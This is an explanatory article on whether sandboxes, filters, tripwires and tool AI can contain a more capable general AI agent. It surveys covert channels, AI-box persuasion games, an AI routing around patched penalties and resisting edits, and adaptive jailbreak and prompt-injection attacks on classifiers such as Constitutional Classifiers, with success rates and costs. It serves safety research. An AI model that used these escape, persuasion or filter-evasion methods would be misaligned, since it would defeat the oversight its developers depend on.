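# Whether narrow countermeasures can contain a more capable general AI agent

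## What is a narrow countermeasure, and what would count as containing an agent?

In AI safety, containment means keeping an AI system's effects within limits that other people set, whatever the system tries. Developers mostly attempt this with ordinary security tools. They run the system on an isolated computer, put a program in front of it to block dangerous requests, and set alarms on files it should not open. Each is a narrow countermeasure, a defence that stops one kind of action or guards one boundary without any general understanding of what it faces. A firewall, for example, can check where network traffic is going but cannot work out what the traffic is for.

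A general agent is an AI system that can pursue goals over many steps and in many domains, including ones its defenders did not foresee. The question is whether narrow countermeasures can contain such an agent once it is more capable than they are and can adapt to them. Computer security researchers have studied close versions of this question for half a century.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it cannot leak the data it receives. He imagined a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program. Existing systems could already stop the program from reading files it should not see, but it might still do its job badly or pass the data to its owner. The customer could use the wrong output as evidence for a complaint, but there would generally be no sign of a leak.

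Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as a program saving the data in a file that the program's owner can read later. Less obviously, a program could encode a few bits in the bill for its services, or vary its load on the machine while a second program measures the changes in speed. The load channel is slow and noisy, but codes from information theory can make it reliable as long as the load has any effect on the machine's speed. Lampson sorted the paths into storage, legitimate channels that the program needs (such as the bill), and covert channels that were never meant to carry information.

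His simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program. This is sufficient for confinement but quite impractical, because it rules out even routine operating system services, which can leak. He therefore allowed calls to other programs if those programs were either trusted or also confined. To prevent leaks through the bill and the machine load, he proposed "masking", in which the customer specifies both in advance and the supervisor, the trusted core of the operating system, forces the program to conform, slowing it down if necessary.

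Lampson thought the number of channels through a supervisor "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", so a defender could in principle list them all and block each one. But he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Much of the later argument about AI is about which of these remarks deserves more weight.

### From a leaky program to an agent with goals

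Lampson considered a program that leaks on behalf of its owner, whereas AI researchers worry about one that looks for a way out in pursuit of its own task. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) applied the confinement problem to AI, and *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) turned it into something like an engineering specification. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that performs at a roughly human level on most cognitive tasks.

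The running example is an agent that plays Super Mario for points. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to the largest number its memory can hold, 2³¹ − 1. An agent built only to raise the score would treat such a bug like any other game mechanic. If the software around the game can register a higher number, the agent has a reason to break into the host computer, even if nobody gave it the goal of escaping.

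Babcock and colleagues define containment as preventing the AGI from tampering with its environment without authorisation and keeping observations of it trustworthy during tests. The second requirement goes well beyond Lampson. An agent that rewrites the log of its own test has defeated its container, even if it sends no data outside. They therefore regard an air gap (a physical disconnection from outside networks) as insufficient. Their ideal container also halts the agent when a check fails, lets developers repeat a run exactly, restores the hardware to a clean state afterwards and keeps parallel experiments from communicating. In 2016, they knew of no software that did all of this. The demands are high because developers find out whether an agent is safe by testing it, and the test itself may be unsafe.

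### Four kinds of narrow countermeasure

**Barriers** limit what an agent can reach. The usual barrier is a sandbox, an environment that runs untrusted code with restricted access to everything outside it. Many sandboxes are virtual machines, simulated computers that run on a real one. An agent that repairs a company's website might get a virtual machine that has a copy of the site's code but no customer records, and that allows egress (traffic leaving the sandbox) only to a library of software packages. This follows the principle of least privilege, that a system should have only the access its task needs.

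The word "sandbox" is also used more loosely, which causes confusion. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) points out that AI researchers also apply it to simulators and supervised trials, which are meant to produce evidence about a system and may do little to contain it. Good behaviour in a simulator supports a claim about how the system behaves under those conditions, but does not show that the simulator could contain it.

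**Filters** inspect inputs or outputs and block some of them. A typical filter is a classifier, trained on many examples, that stops a chatbot from answering requests for help with a weapon. A filter's task differs in kind from a barrier's. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that whether a program may carry out a given operation is a conventional security decision, which fixed rules can settle, but that detecting a malicious purpose concealed in a model or a text requires answering an open-ended question about meaning.

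**Traps** only reveal or mislead whoever touches them. A developer might leave a fake password, with an alarm attached, in a folder that the agent has no reason to open for its task. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) distinguish semantic tripwires, which react to the content of an agent's plans, from technical ones, which react to events such as a program modifying itself. Traps restrain nothing on their own, so somebody has to act on the alarm. Babcock and his colleagues warn that developers may switch off a tripwire that seems to give false alarms.

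**Tool AI** is a specialised AI system with little or no freedom to choose its own goals and actions. As a defence, it might search a sandbox's code for flaws so that engineers can repair them before a general agent finds them. A related idea is to replace the general agent with an oracle, a confined AI that can only answer questions. An oracle is narrow in what it can do, but it may have broad knowledge. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates an oracle as strictly safer than a general AI but still not particularly safe, because it could manipulate people and they may come to depend on its answers.

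The kinds overlap at the edges. A filter that relies on a trained classifier is itself a specialised AI, for instance.

### Threat models and adaptive adversaries

A defence is secure only against attackers with certain goals, knowledge and capabilities, which are set out in its threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence because nobody can properly test a claim of security without one. If the makers of an image classifier claim that it withstands small changes to a picture, a large change that fools it does not disprove the claim. This is a fair rule for judging research, but it offers little reassurance when the aim is to contain an agent. According to the 2017 guidelines, none of the off-the-shelf sandboxing tools had been designed with AI containment in mind, so an agent could escape from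 one without disproving anything its makers had claimed.

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, security engineers assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, and they keep secret only small things that are easy to replace, such as encryption keys. Babcock and colleagues suggested that AI containment might be an exception, because researchers control everything the contained system learns from. The suggestion fits a system that has only seen Atari games, but it fits badly with agents built on language models, because their training text includes much of the public internet, including security manuals.

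The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For a contained agent, the relevant points are those where the agent can act from inside the boundary on what lies outside it. Some of these points are easy to overlook. NIST's *side channel* entry describes how an attacker can infer a secret from a program's running time, memory use or power consumption. Lampson's covert channels are similar, but the program sends the signal on purpose. Writers on containment often use "side channel" for any unintended path that information can take.

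The number of possible attacks affects whether repeated repairs can produce a defence that covers them all. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) starts from a limit on fixed defences. In some classes of defence, every defence misses at least one attack. Now suppose that defenders improve the defence in rounds, and that an attack stays covered once it is covered. If there are finitely many attacks and each is eventually covered, then they are all covered by the round that covers the last one. If there are infinitely many, there may be no such round, because some attacks can remain uncovered after every round even though each is eventually covered.

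The result is close to a truism, and it depends on the assumptions that every attack has a repair and that the defenders survive long enough to make it. Still, it gives a reason to keep an agent's permitted actions few and simple, because a program with a handful of fixed commands is much closer to the finite case than a filter that must classify any possible text.

Attackers also differ in how they respond to a defence. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a static adversary, who knows the target's tools and general behaviour but not the defence around it, from an adaptive adversary, who knows the defence and shapes the attack to evade it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an adversary who searches for it may go almost straight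 to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences for language models. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

A general agent that can see what blocked it and try something else is an adaptive adversary in practice, even if nobody built it to attack anything.

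### Three meanings of "more capable"

An agent may be more capable than its defences because it is better at one task. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is the standard example of great skill without breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that a well-known taxonomy classes it as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". An agent with comparable skill at finding software flaws threatens the barrier itself, since it may find bugs that every human reviewer missed, but defenders at least know which barrier to strengthen.

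An agent may also be more capable in the sense that it is competent in more domains. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) uses as its model for grading systems, scores breadth separately from performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives predicting protein structure as an example of a narrow ability and learning new skills as an example of a general one. Breadth lets an agent choose how to escape. According to the 2017 guidelines, an AGI good at hacking might exploit a security flaw, one strong in technology might find a surprising side channel, and one strong in social manipulation might persuade a person to let it out. Even a flawless virtual machine offers no protection against persuasion. The agent does not need to be the best in the world at any of these skills if one of the escape routes is poorly guarded.

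The third possibility is that the agent is faster, or that there are many copies of it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) based his case against confinement on speed alone. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The masters would get through about half a minute of thought for every year of the prisoner's, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually devise "helpful advice" that would also get the door opened. Many copies can get past a defence by making many attempts. If a filter stops 999 attempts in 1,000 and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In 5,000 attempts it exceeds 99%. Real attempts are seldom independent, and a defender who limits their number or learns from failed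 ones can do much better.

Speed can only partly substitute for insight. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would arrive at any human idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, similarly distinguishes between minds that are faster, minds made up of many smaller ones, and minds of better quality. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, he adds that each could ultimately lead to the others. Defenders who prepare for one kind of advantage may therefore have only limited time before they face another.

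### What counts as success

The strictest standard is that the agent never gets out. The 2017 guidelines call containment that meets this standard "heavy" and require strong theoretical reason to believe that it cannot be circumvented. That reason has to come from something like a proof or a physical limit, because ordinary testing cannot supply it. In one of the guidelines' examples, the agent can output only a few yes-or-no answers, in shuffled order.

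A weaker standard accepts that the agent may get out, but only with great effort or after a long delay. Lampson allowed for this when he noted that a customer who can tolerate some leakage could cap the capacity of the covert channels. How much a cap helps depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in a little over four minutes, while a terabyte of data takes roughly 250,000 years. Yampolskiy also aims for delay in *The AI containment problem*. He thinks long-term confinement is unlikely to be possible and hopes his protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

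Under a third standard, the agent may break through part of its container, so long as somebody notices and stops it before it does harm. Babcock and colleagues rely on this standard when they combine layers of sandboxing with intrusion detection, so that developers can shut the agent down before it builds on a first success. The standard works well for break-ins that take several steps but poorly for leaks, since a leak may leave no trace and nobody can recall a secret once it is out. The person who reads the alarm also has to act faster than the agent.

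Much of the disagreement about containment comes from people holding it to different standards. Vinge had a permanent prison in mind when he called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could safely examine and use the results of superhuman machines under rules or physical confinement. Babcock and colleagues quote Vinge's verdict and agree that containment is no long-term solution, yet they recommend it for testing agents while researchers work on making them safe without it. Their position is consistent, because a sandbox that an agent could leave after three weeks of effort fails as a permanent prison but may be adequate for a test that lasts an afternoon. Whether it would also meet the third standard depends on who reads the logs and how often.

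## Why might a general agent defeat any specific defence?

The case for pessimism is older than today's AI agents. It rests largely on two arguments by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, role-playing games he began in 2002, and a proof that six computer scientists published in 2021.

### Blocking one route at a time

Suppose an AI system ranks its possible actions by how well they serve its goal, and its developers object to the top-ranked action and add a penalty for it. The system then picks the best action that avoids the penalty. This new action is probably very similar to the old one, since whatever made the old one score well is likely to make actions like it score well too. Yudkowsky calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy".

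Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it discovers that it could give people heroin. The programmers penalise heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official list, so it plans to invent a new one. When they forbid it to drug people by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do it, and later to advertise heroin to volunteers. After one more patch, it goes back to taking out the rubbish. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains directly, it is capable enough to prevent further edits. Each patch dealt with the options that existed when the programmers wrote it, and the problem returned when the AI gained new ones.

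The story is about penalties inside an AI's goals, but much of the reasoning also applies to external barriers and filters. For example, an agent that cannot download a file from one site may try another site that has the same file.

Arbital sets out the conditions the argument depends on. The agent must choose actions by searching for ones that lead to its goal. The domain must be so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the near neighbours of a forbidden action. The developers must also be unable to state exactly what they value. Chess doesn't meet this last condition, because checkmate defines success completely, so a chess program doesn't need endless patches. The condition matters less for containment than for the happiness story, because a developer who wants no network traffic to leave a machine can say precisely that without a theory of human values.

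The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that reasonable people would not build a system to maximise something minus a list of ad hoc exceptions, because the design looks hopeless from the start. He may be right about how people would specify goals, but a developer who restricts a task-trained agent with a list of forbidden commands has built something quite close to that design.

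*Chaining the evil genie*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the inference that patching is pointless because there is always another loophole. The inference assumes that the agent's chance of success stays high however many constraints the developers add, which the essay calls the "unbeatability hypothesis". The essay suggests that the chance might instead fall from 99% to 90% to 80% and onwards, in which case patching is ordinary debugging. The percentages are invented, but the logical point is sound, because a later loophole can be much harder to use than an earlier one.

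One constraint can also block a plan that gets around another. In the essay's example, an AI may make at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000, within a year and without causing any deaths. A plan to hide for decades while gathering power gets around the limit on paperclips but breaks the time limit. However, according to the essay, this all depends on implementing the constraints faithfully. A time limit that relies on a computer's clock is no use if the AI can change the clock.

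Even an incomplete list of blocks can change what an agent does. Suppose the permitted way of doing a task is worth 7 to an agent, and five forbidden shortcuts are worth 10, 9, 8, 6 and 5 after allowing for their difficulty. Once the defender blocks the best three, the agent prefers the permitted way. But if the permitted way stops working, its value drops to zero and the defender has to block all five shortcuts. A more capable agent may also find the fourth shortcut so easy that its value rises from 6 to 9, above that of the permitted way. Much of the dispute is about how often permitted ways stop working and how often greater capability makes an unblocked shortcut the better option.

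Yudkowsky's conclusion is narrower than the slogan. On Arbital, he recommends that an AI choose only from approved kinds of action, rather than from every conceivable action not on a list of prohibitions. His argument is therefore strong against blocklists but supports allowlists.

### Options that the defender cannot list

The people who write an allowlist still need to know what an agent could do with the permitted actions. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives a reason to doubt that they would. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well by making the predicted moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all. An AI can also surprise people without being more capable overall, if it searches among options that humans rarely consider.

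In a stronger version of the argument, the agent knows facts that the defender does not. *Strong uncontainability*, a related entry, gives the example of someone from the 10th century predicting how people in the 20th century would cool a house. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living room, but not an air conditioner. Even with the blueprint, they would not see why it worked, because they would not know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity drives a motor. A defender who lacked the relevant facts could likewise read an agent's whole plan and still see no reason to stop it.

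People may be able to limit an agent's moves even when they can't predict them. A beginner playing Deep Blue has no idea what it will play next but can be certain that the move will be legal. How far such certainty extends depends on the domain. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of chemistry, which people understand well enough to be confident that no intelligence can turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. There is much less certainty about human psychology, which is complicated and which people keep finding new ways to exploit. The entry leaves open whether the best achievable confidence in a sandbox without rich outputs is "more like 20% or 80%".

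In *Option control*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes plans that humans could not have thought of from plans that they could not detect in time once under way. Defenders cannot block the first kind in advance but might still catch it with an alarm, while an alarm would come too late for the second kind. He adds that defenders may miss plans that any competent person could have thought of, because there are too many. Twenty on/off settings, for example, have 1,048,576 combinations. This problem can arise without superintelligence, and it probably matters most for present systems.

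Carlsmith doubts that people helped only by fairly weak AIs could block every path open to a full superintelligence in a complex environment. But he also thinks general pessimism of this sort has led researchers to neglect ways of limiting what an AI can do, especially for AIs at around human level.

### The AI-box conversations

One old proposal is to seal the AI in a machine where it can only exchange text with a human gatekeeper. Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently capable AI would talk the gatekeeper into releasing it. When people told him that no words could make them do so, he offered to play the AI against them as gatekeeper in a private text chat of at least two hours, and to pay them if he failed. Nathan Russell took the bet in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out.

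Yudkowsky wrote the full rules only after the second game, though he says he followed the rules for the AI player in both. The AI player cannot offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but must keep talking until time is up. *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three later games against people who had offered much larger stakes. Yudkowsky won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, with three wins in five games.

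Almost nothing else about these games is public, because the rules forbid either player to reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky didn't want sceptics to read a transcript and say they would have resisted. The only hint he had given by then was that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way". Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell what persuaded the gatekeepers, or whether it would have worked on someone with different beliefs about AI.

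Other people have since played the AI box game, with mixed results. Tuxedage reported winning as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports a gatekeeper's loss. In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI's player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. Nobody knows how often the AI wins overall, because players choose whether to write up their games.

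Yudkowsky describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if his five games were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. The games do refute the claim that no words could persuade a person who has firmly resolved to refuse, since a single release is enough to refute it. Presumably an AI that was better at persuasion than Yudkowsky would do at least as well.

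The games are much weaker evidence against a well-designed procedure. One commenter on the frustrated player's post observed that a real gatekeeper could sleep on the decision and consult other people. The rules allow neither, and a gatekeeper who asks for a week to think is told that a week has passed. They also give one person sole power to release the AI, whereas a developer can make sure that nobody who talks to it has that power. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* suggests that the games, a handful of unpublished conversations, may have helped convince early AI safety researchers that containment was a dead end.

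### A proof from the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that perfect containment is mathematically impossible. Their proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly in every case. Roughly, if such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

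Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and *lets it act* when there is not. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that can determine in finite time, for any program R and any input D, whether running R on D would harm humans. They prove that no such procedure exists.

1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
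2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm causes harm if T halts on I. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets to the harmful part.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T halts, and the answer "harmless" means that it does not.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

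To apply this to AI, the paper assumes that a superintelligent machine can run any program and can take at least one harmful action.

The proof is correct, but it does not depend on the agent's intelligence. The same five steps apply to any device that can run arbitrary programs and do some damage, including a smartphone. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people use smartphones safely enough without any proof, but doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That doubt may be reasonable, but it does not follow from the theorem.

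The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the core of the proof to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property. Yampolskiy cites the same theorem in a paper that treats cognitive uncontainability as an impossibility result. CSER objects that engineers need to judge only the program in front of them, which they may have designed to be easy to check. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, though it grants that a complex system may be very hard to predict in practice.

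One of the paper's examples now illustrates both positions. A "busy beaver" is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible before halting, given its number of internal states. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that nobody had settled the five-state case, where the record holder, found in 1989, runs for 47,176,870 steps. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that no five-state machine beats it. So people can settle particular cases of an undecidable problem, but this one took 35 years from the discovery of the record holder.

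A larger gap in the argument is its requirement that the control strategy allow every harmless action. A container that may refuse harmless programs does not need to classify every program correctly. It could spend a day looking for a proof that a program is safe, run the program if it finds one, and refuse otherwise. This procedure always finishes, and it never runs a harmful program as long as its proofs are sound and its definition of "safe" is right. Given HaltHarm, it refuses whenever it cannot prove that T runs forever, so it refuses some harmless programs. Turing's result guarantees some mistaken refusals, but it does not limit how useful the programs it allows can be.

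Alfonseca and colleagues partly anticipate this. They concede that approximate methods might, at best, reduce the error rate to an arbitrarily small positive number. They also consider formal verification, which uses machine-checked proofs that a program meets a stated specification, but reject it because it works only for restricted classes of programs. In their view, problems such as epidemics and climate change require machines without those restrictions. That is a claim about how much usefulness a safe system would have to give up, which computability theory does not settle. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, does not separate this claim from the computability result.

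### Noughts and crosses

The main reply to the pessimists is that defenders set the rules. Before the agent acts, they decide which commands exist, what may cross the boundary and who reads it. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* describes a game of chess in which a superintelligence has only its king and pawns. An ordinary player with a full set of pieces would win, because some positions are lost however skilled the player is. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, make a related argument based on the limits that physics and information theory place on any agent.

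Noughts and crosses is the clearest example of a game where a fixed defence works against any opponent, and Arbital accepts it. The defender can play from a lookup table that contains one reply to every position. To build the table, the defender marks each finished board as a win, a draw or a loss for the defender, then works backwards. On the defender's turns, the table stores the move that leads to the best result. On the attacker's turns, the defender assumes the attacker will make the move that is worst for the defender. For example, when the attacker opens in the centre, the table has to contain a corner reply, because a reply on the edge lets a good attacker force a win. Working back to the empty board shows that the defender can always get at least a draw.

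An attacker who moves first has nine choices, then at most seven, five, three and one, since the table fixes every reply. That makes at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 945 possible games, few enough for a person to check by hand. The table has no understanding of the game or its opponent, yet no intelligence can beat it, because intelligence helps an attacker choose among the available moves, and here every choice leads to a draw or a loss.

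The advantage fades in larger games. Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and researchers didn't prove until 2007 that it too is a draw with perfect play. A complete table for chess is infeasible, but perfect tables exist for endings with seven or fewer pieces. Removing permissions from a sandbox is a bit like removing pieces from the board, because it brings the number of possibilities closer to what somebody can check in full.

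The guarantee in noughts and crosses covers only moves on the board. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a player that uses its own circuits as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. Such a player isn't limited to the board, because every computer is part of the physical world, which has far more possible moves than any game.

A real boundary is more like the game when few different things can cross it. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 possible messages, which a defender could consider one by one. A message of 1,000 characters, using only letters and spaces, allows more than 10¹⁴³¹. Babcock and colleagues accept that limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice questions would stop it from talking its way out, but would also make it much less useful.

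Defence is also easier when the defender can recognise a loss. Anyone can see three in a row in noughts and crosses, and a firewall can check an address by a similarly simple rule, but no lookup table can show whether a paragraph will mislead its reader. Even a yes-or-no answer can do harm if somebody acts on it.

A specific defence works only if the machine enforces the rules that the defender wrote. Babcock and colleagues point out that a program without any networking functions should be unable to open a network connection, however clever it is. In practice, a memory bug in one of its software libraries, or a hardware fault that software can trigger, may let it do things that nobody anticipated. Players who rewrote their score in Super Mario similarly used behaviour that the game's designers had not imagined.

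A defence also depends on the rules staying the same, as they do in noughts and crosses. Developers routinely add tools, packages and network access to a sandbox, and any of these can invalidate a previously correct analysis. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may connect an isolated machine to something else just to get around a technical problem.

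## How have filters fared against attackers who adapt to them?

Simple rules cannot recognise a dangerous paragraph, so developers train programs to do it. Researchers have been breaking such defences for about a decade, and some recent tests also measure how much effort it takes to break them.

### How developers train a filter

Constitutional Classifiers, developed by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have the best public record of any filters. They block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should block, such as buying restricted chemicals, and what it should allow, such as school chemistry. A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests then wrote questions and answers for each category.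 The team translated and paraphrased these for variety, added known attacks and new ones written by a model, and mixed in harmless conversations. They then trained two classifiers on the results, one that reads what the user types and one that reads the answer as the model writes it.

The second classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also cuts off more answers to innocent questions. Because the classifier generalises from examples, it can catch wordings that nobody listed, but nobody can predict how it will handle text unlike anything in its training.

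### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

The simplest way to test a filter is to run a collection of known attacks and count how many get through. If a filter misses 10 out of 1,000 wordings of a dangerous request, the measured attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds one of those ten can use it every time.

A filter is most likely to stop known attacks, since developers often train it on those attacks or similar ones. Nasr and colleagues argue that real attacks will inevitably differ from the training examples. They add that defences with near-zero reported attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

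In an adaptive test, the tester acts as an attacker who adapts to the defence. The tester tries some candidate attacks, scores them, keeps the best, alters those and repeats. A person, a search program or a language model trained on the scores can do the altering. Testers may have a full copy of the defended system, only its confidence scores, or only its final output. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could hold at all, not how much computing it would take to break. Even a test like this cannot prove that a filter is secure, and can at best show that a serious attempt to break it failed.

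### Defences broken from 2017 to 2025

The early work was on images. An adversarial example is a picture altered so that a classifier mislabels it, though a person would hardly notice the change. By 2017, several groups had proposed detectors for such pictures. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and broke all of them by tailoring the attack to each one. Many of the detectors failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties thought to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. The detectors had picked up features of the existing attacks that a new attack could avoid.

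Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences by adapting their attacks to them. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference and broke six completely and one partially. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more, even though the inventors had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Tramèr's group chose the thirteen to be instructive, so they are not a random sample. One approach, generating new attacks against the classifier throughout its training, partly survived. According to Nasr and colleagues, it gives meaningful protection, but only against the range of attacks used in training.

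Their own study applied the method to two kinds of attack on language models. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. A *prompt injection* hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. Two defences that rely on careful prompting let through as little as 1% of a standard set of injections, but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Another defence, which trains the model on past attacks, let through 2% of the standard injections and 96% of the adaptive ones.

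Four of the twelve defences were stand-alone filters. The adaptive search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The search could see each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker often cannot. But participants in a competition of over 500 people had less feedback and still produced 123 successful injections against filters in the strictest setting. Many of the successful texts looked harmless, so a filter could not have blocked them without also blocking many ordinary messages.

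Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time on a hidden dummy task and compares the two runs. Keeping this design secret helped a little, but not nearly enough. Attackers who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and those with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time.

These percentages come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Apart from Model Armor, the filters were small classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. A sceptic could reasonably say that the study broke weak filters and that a company with more resources would do better.

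### The strongest filters so far

Anthropic's first test of Constitutional Classifiers supports the sceptic. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a guarded model, described the system to them and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. About 183 people took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten target questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

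That filter was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, which added 0.38 percentage points to refusals and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In tests on an automated collection of attacks, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The two headline results, thousands of hours of human attack and few added refusals, therefore come from different systems.

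The participants also found weaknesses outside the filter itself. An error in the surrounding software let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the way Anthropic graded answers rather than defeating the filter. The filter therefore looks better than the raw scores suggest, but the contest was also partly a test of the grading.

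In a later public challenge, by contrast, four participants got a guarded model to answer all eight questions, and one had a fully universal jailbreak, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026). Participants spent about 3,700 hours over seven days and held more than 300,000 chats with the model.

Anthropic published a successor in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traced some of the earlier design's failures to judging questions and answers separately, since an answer can seem harmless without its question. The new design judges them together. It first screens traffic with a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computation and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

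The table compares the earlier design with three stages of the new one. A high-risk flaw is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk flaws | Attack attempts | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost of the filter (earlier design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
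| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear. The security gain is less certain, because the final version had only 1,736 hours of testing and the counts of flaws are small. The difference between the last two rows could easily be luck. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 flaws on average, but one or none about 12% of the time.

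Even a large bounty programme can miss jailbreaks that exist. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, despite hundreds of thousands of attempts, but that experts outside it did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Automated attacks on the strongest filters

In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced what it believed was the first fully automated attack to beat Constitutional Classifiers. The only feedback the search program received from each attempt was whether the filter had blocked it. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports the share of expected technical details that appeared in the model's answers to dangerous biology questions. That share was 0% without the attack and averaged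 25.5% with it, and basic further prompting raised it to 68%. The search took about 660,000 queries and cost $330. A similar search against the input filter of OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 75.6% for $210.

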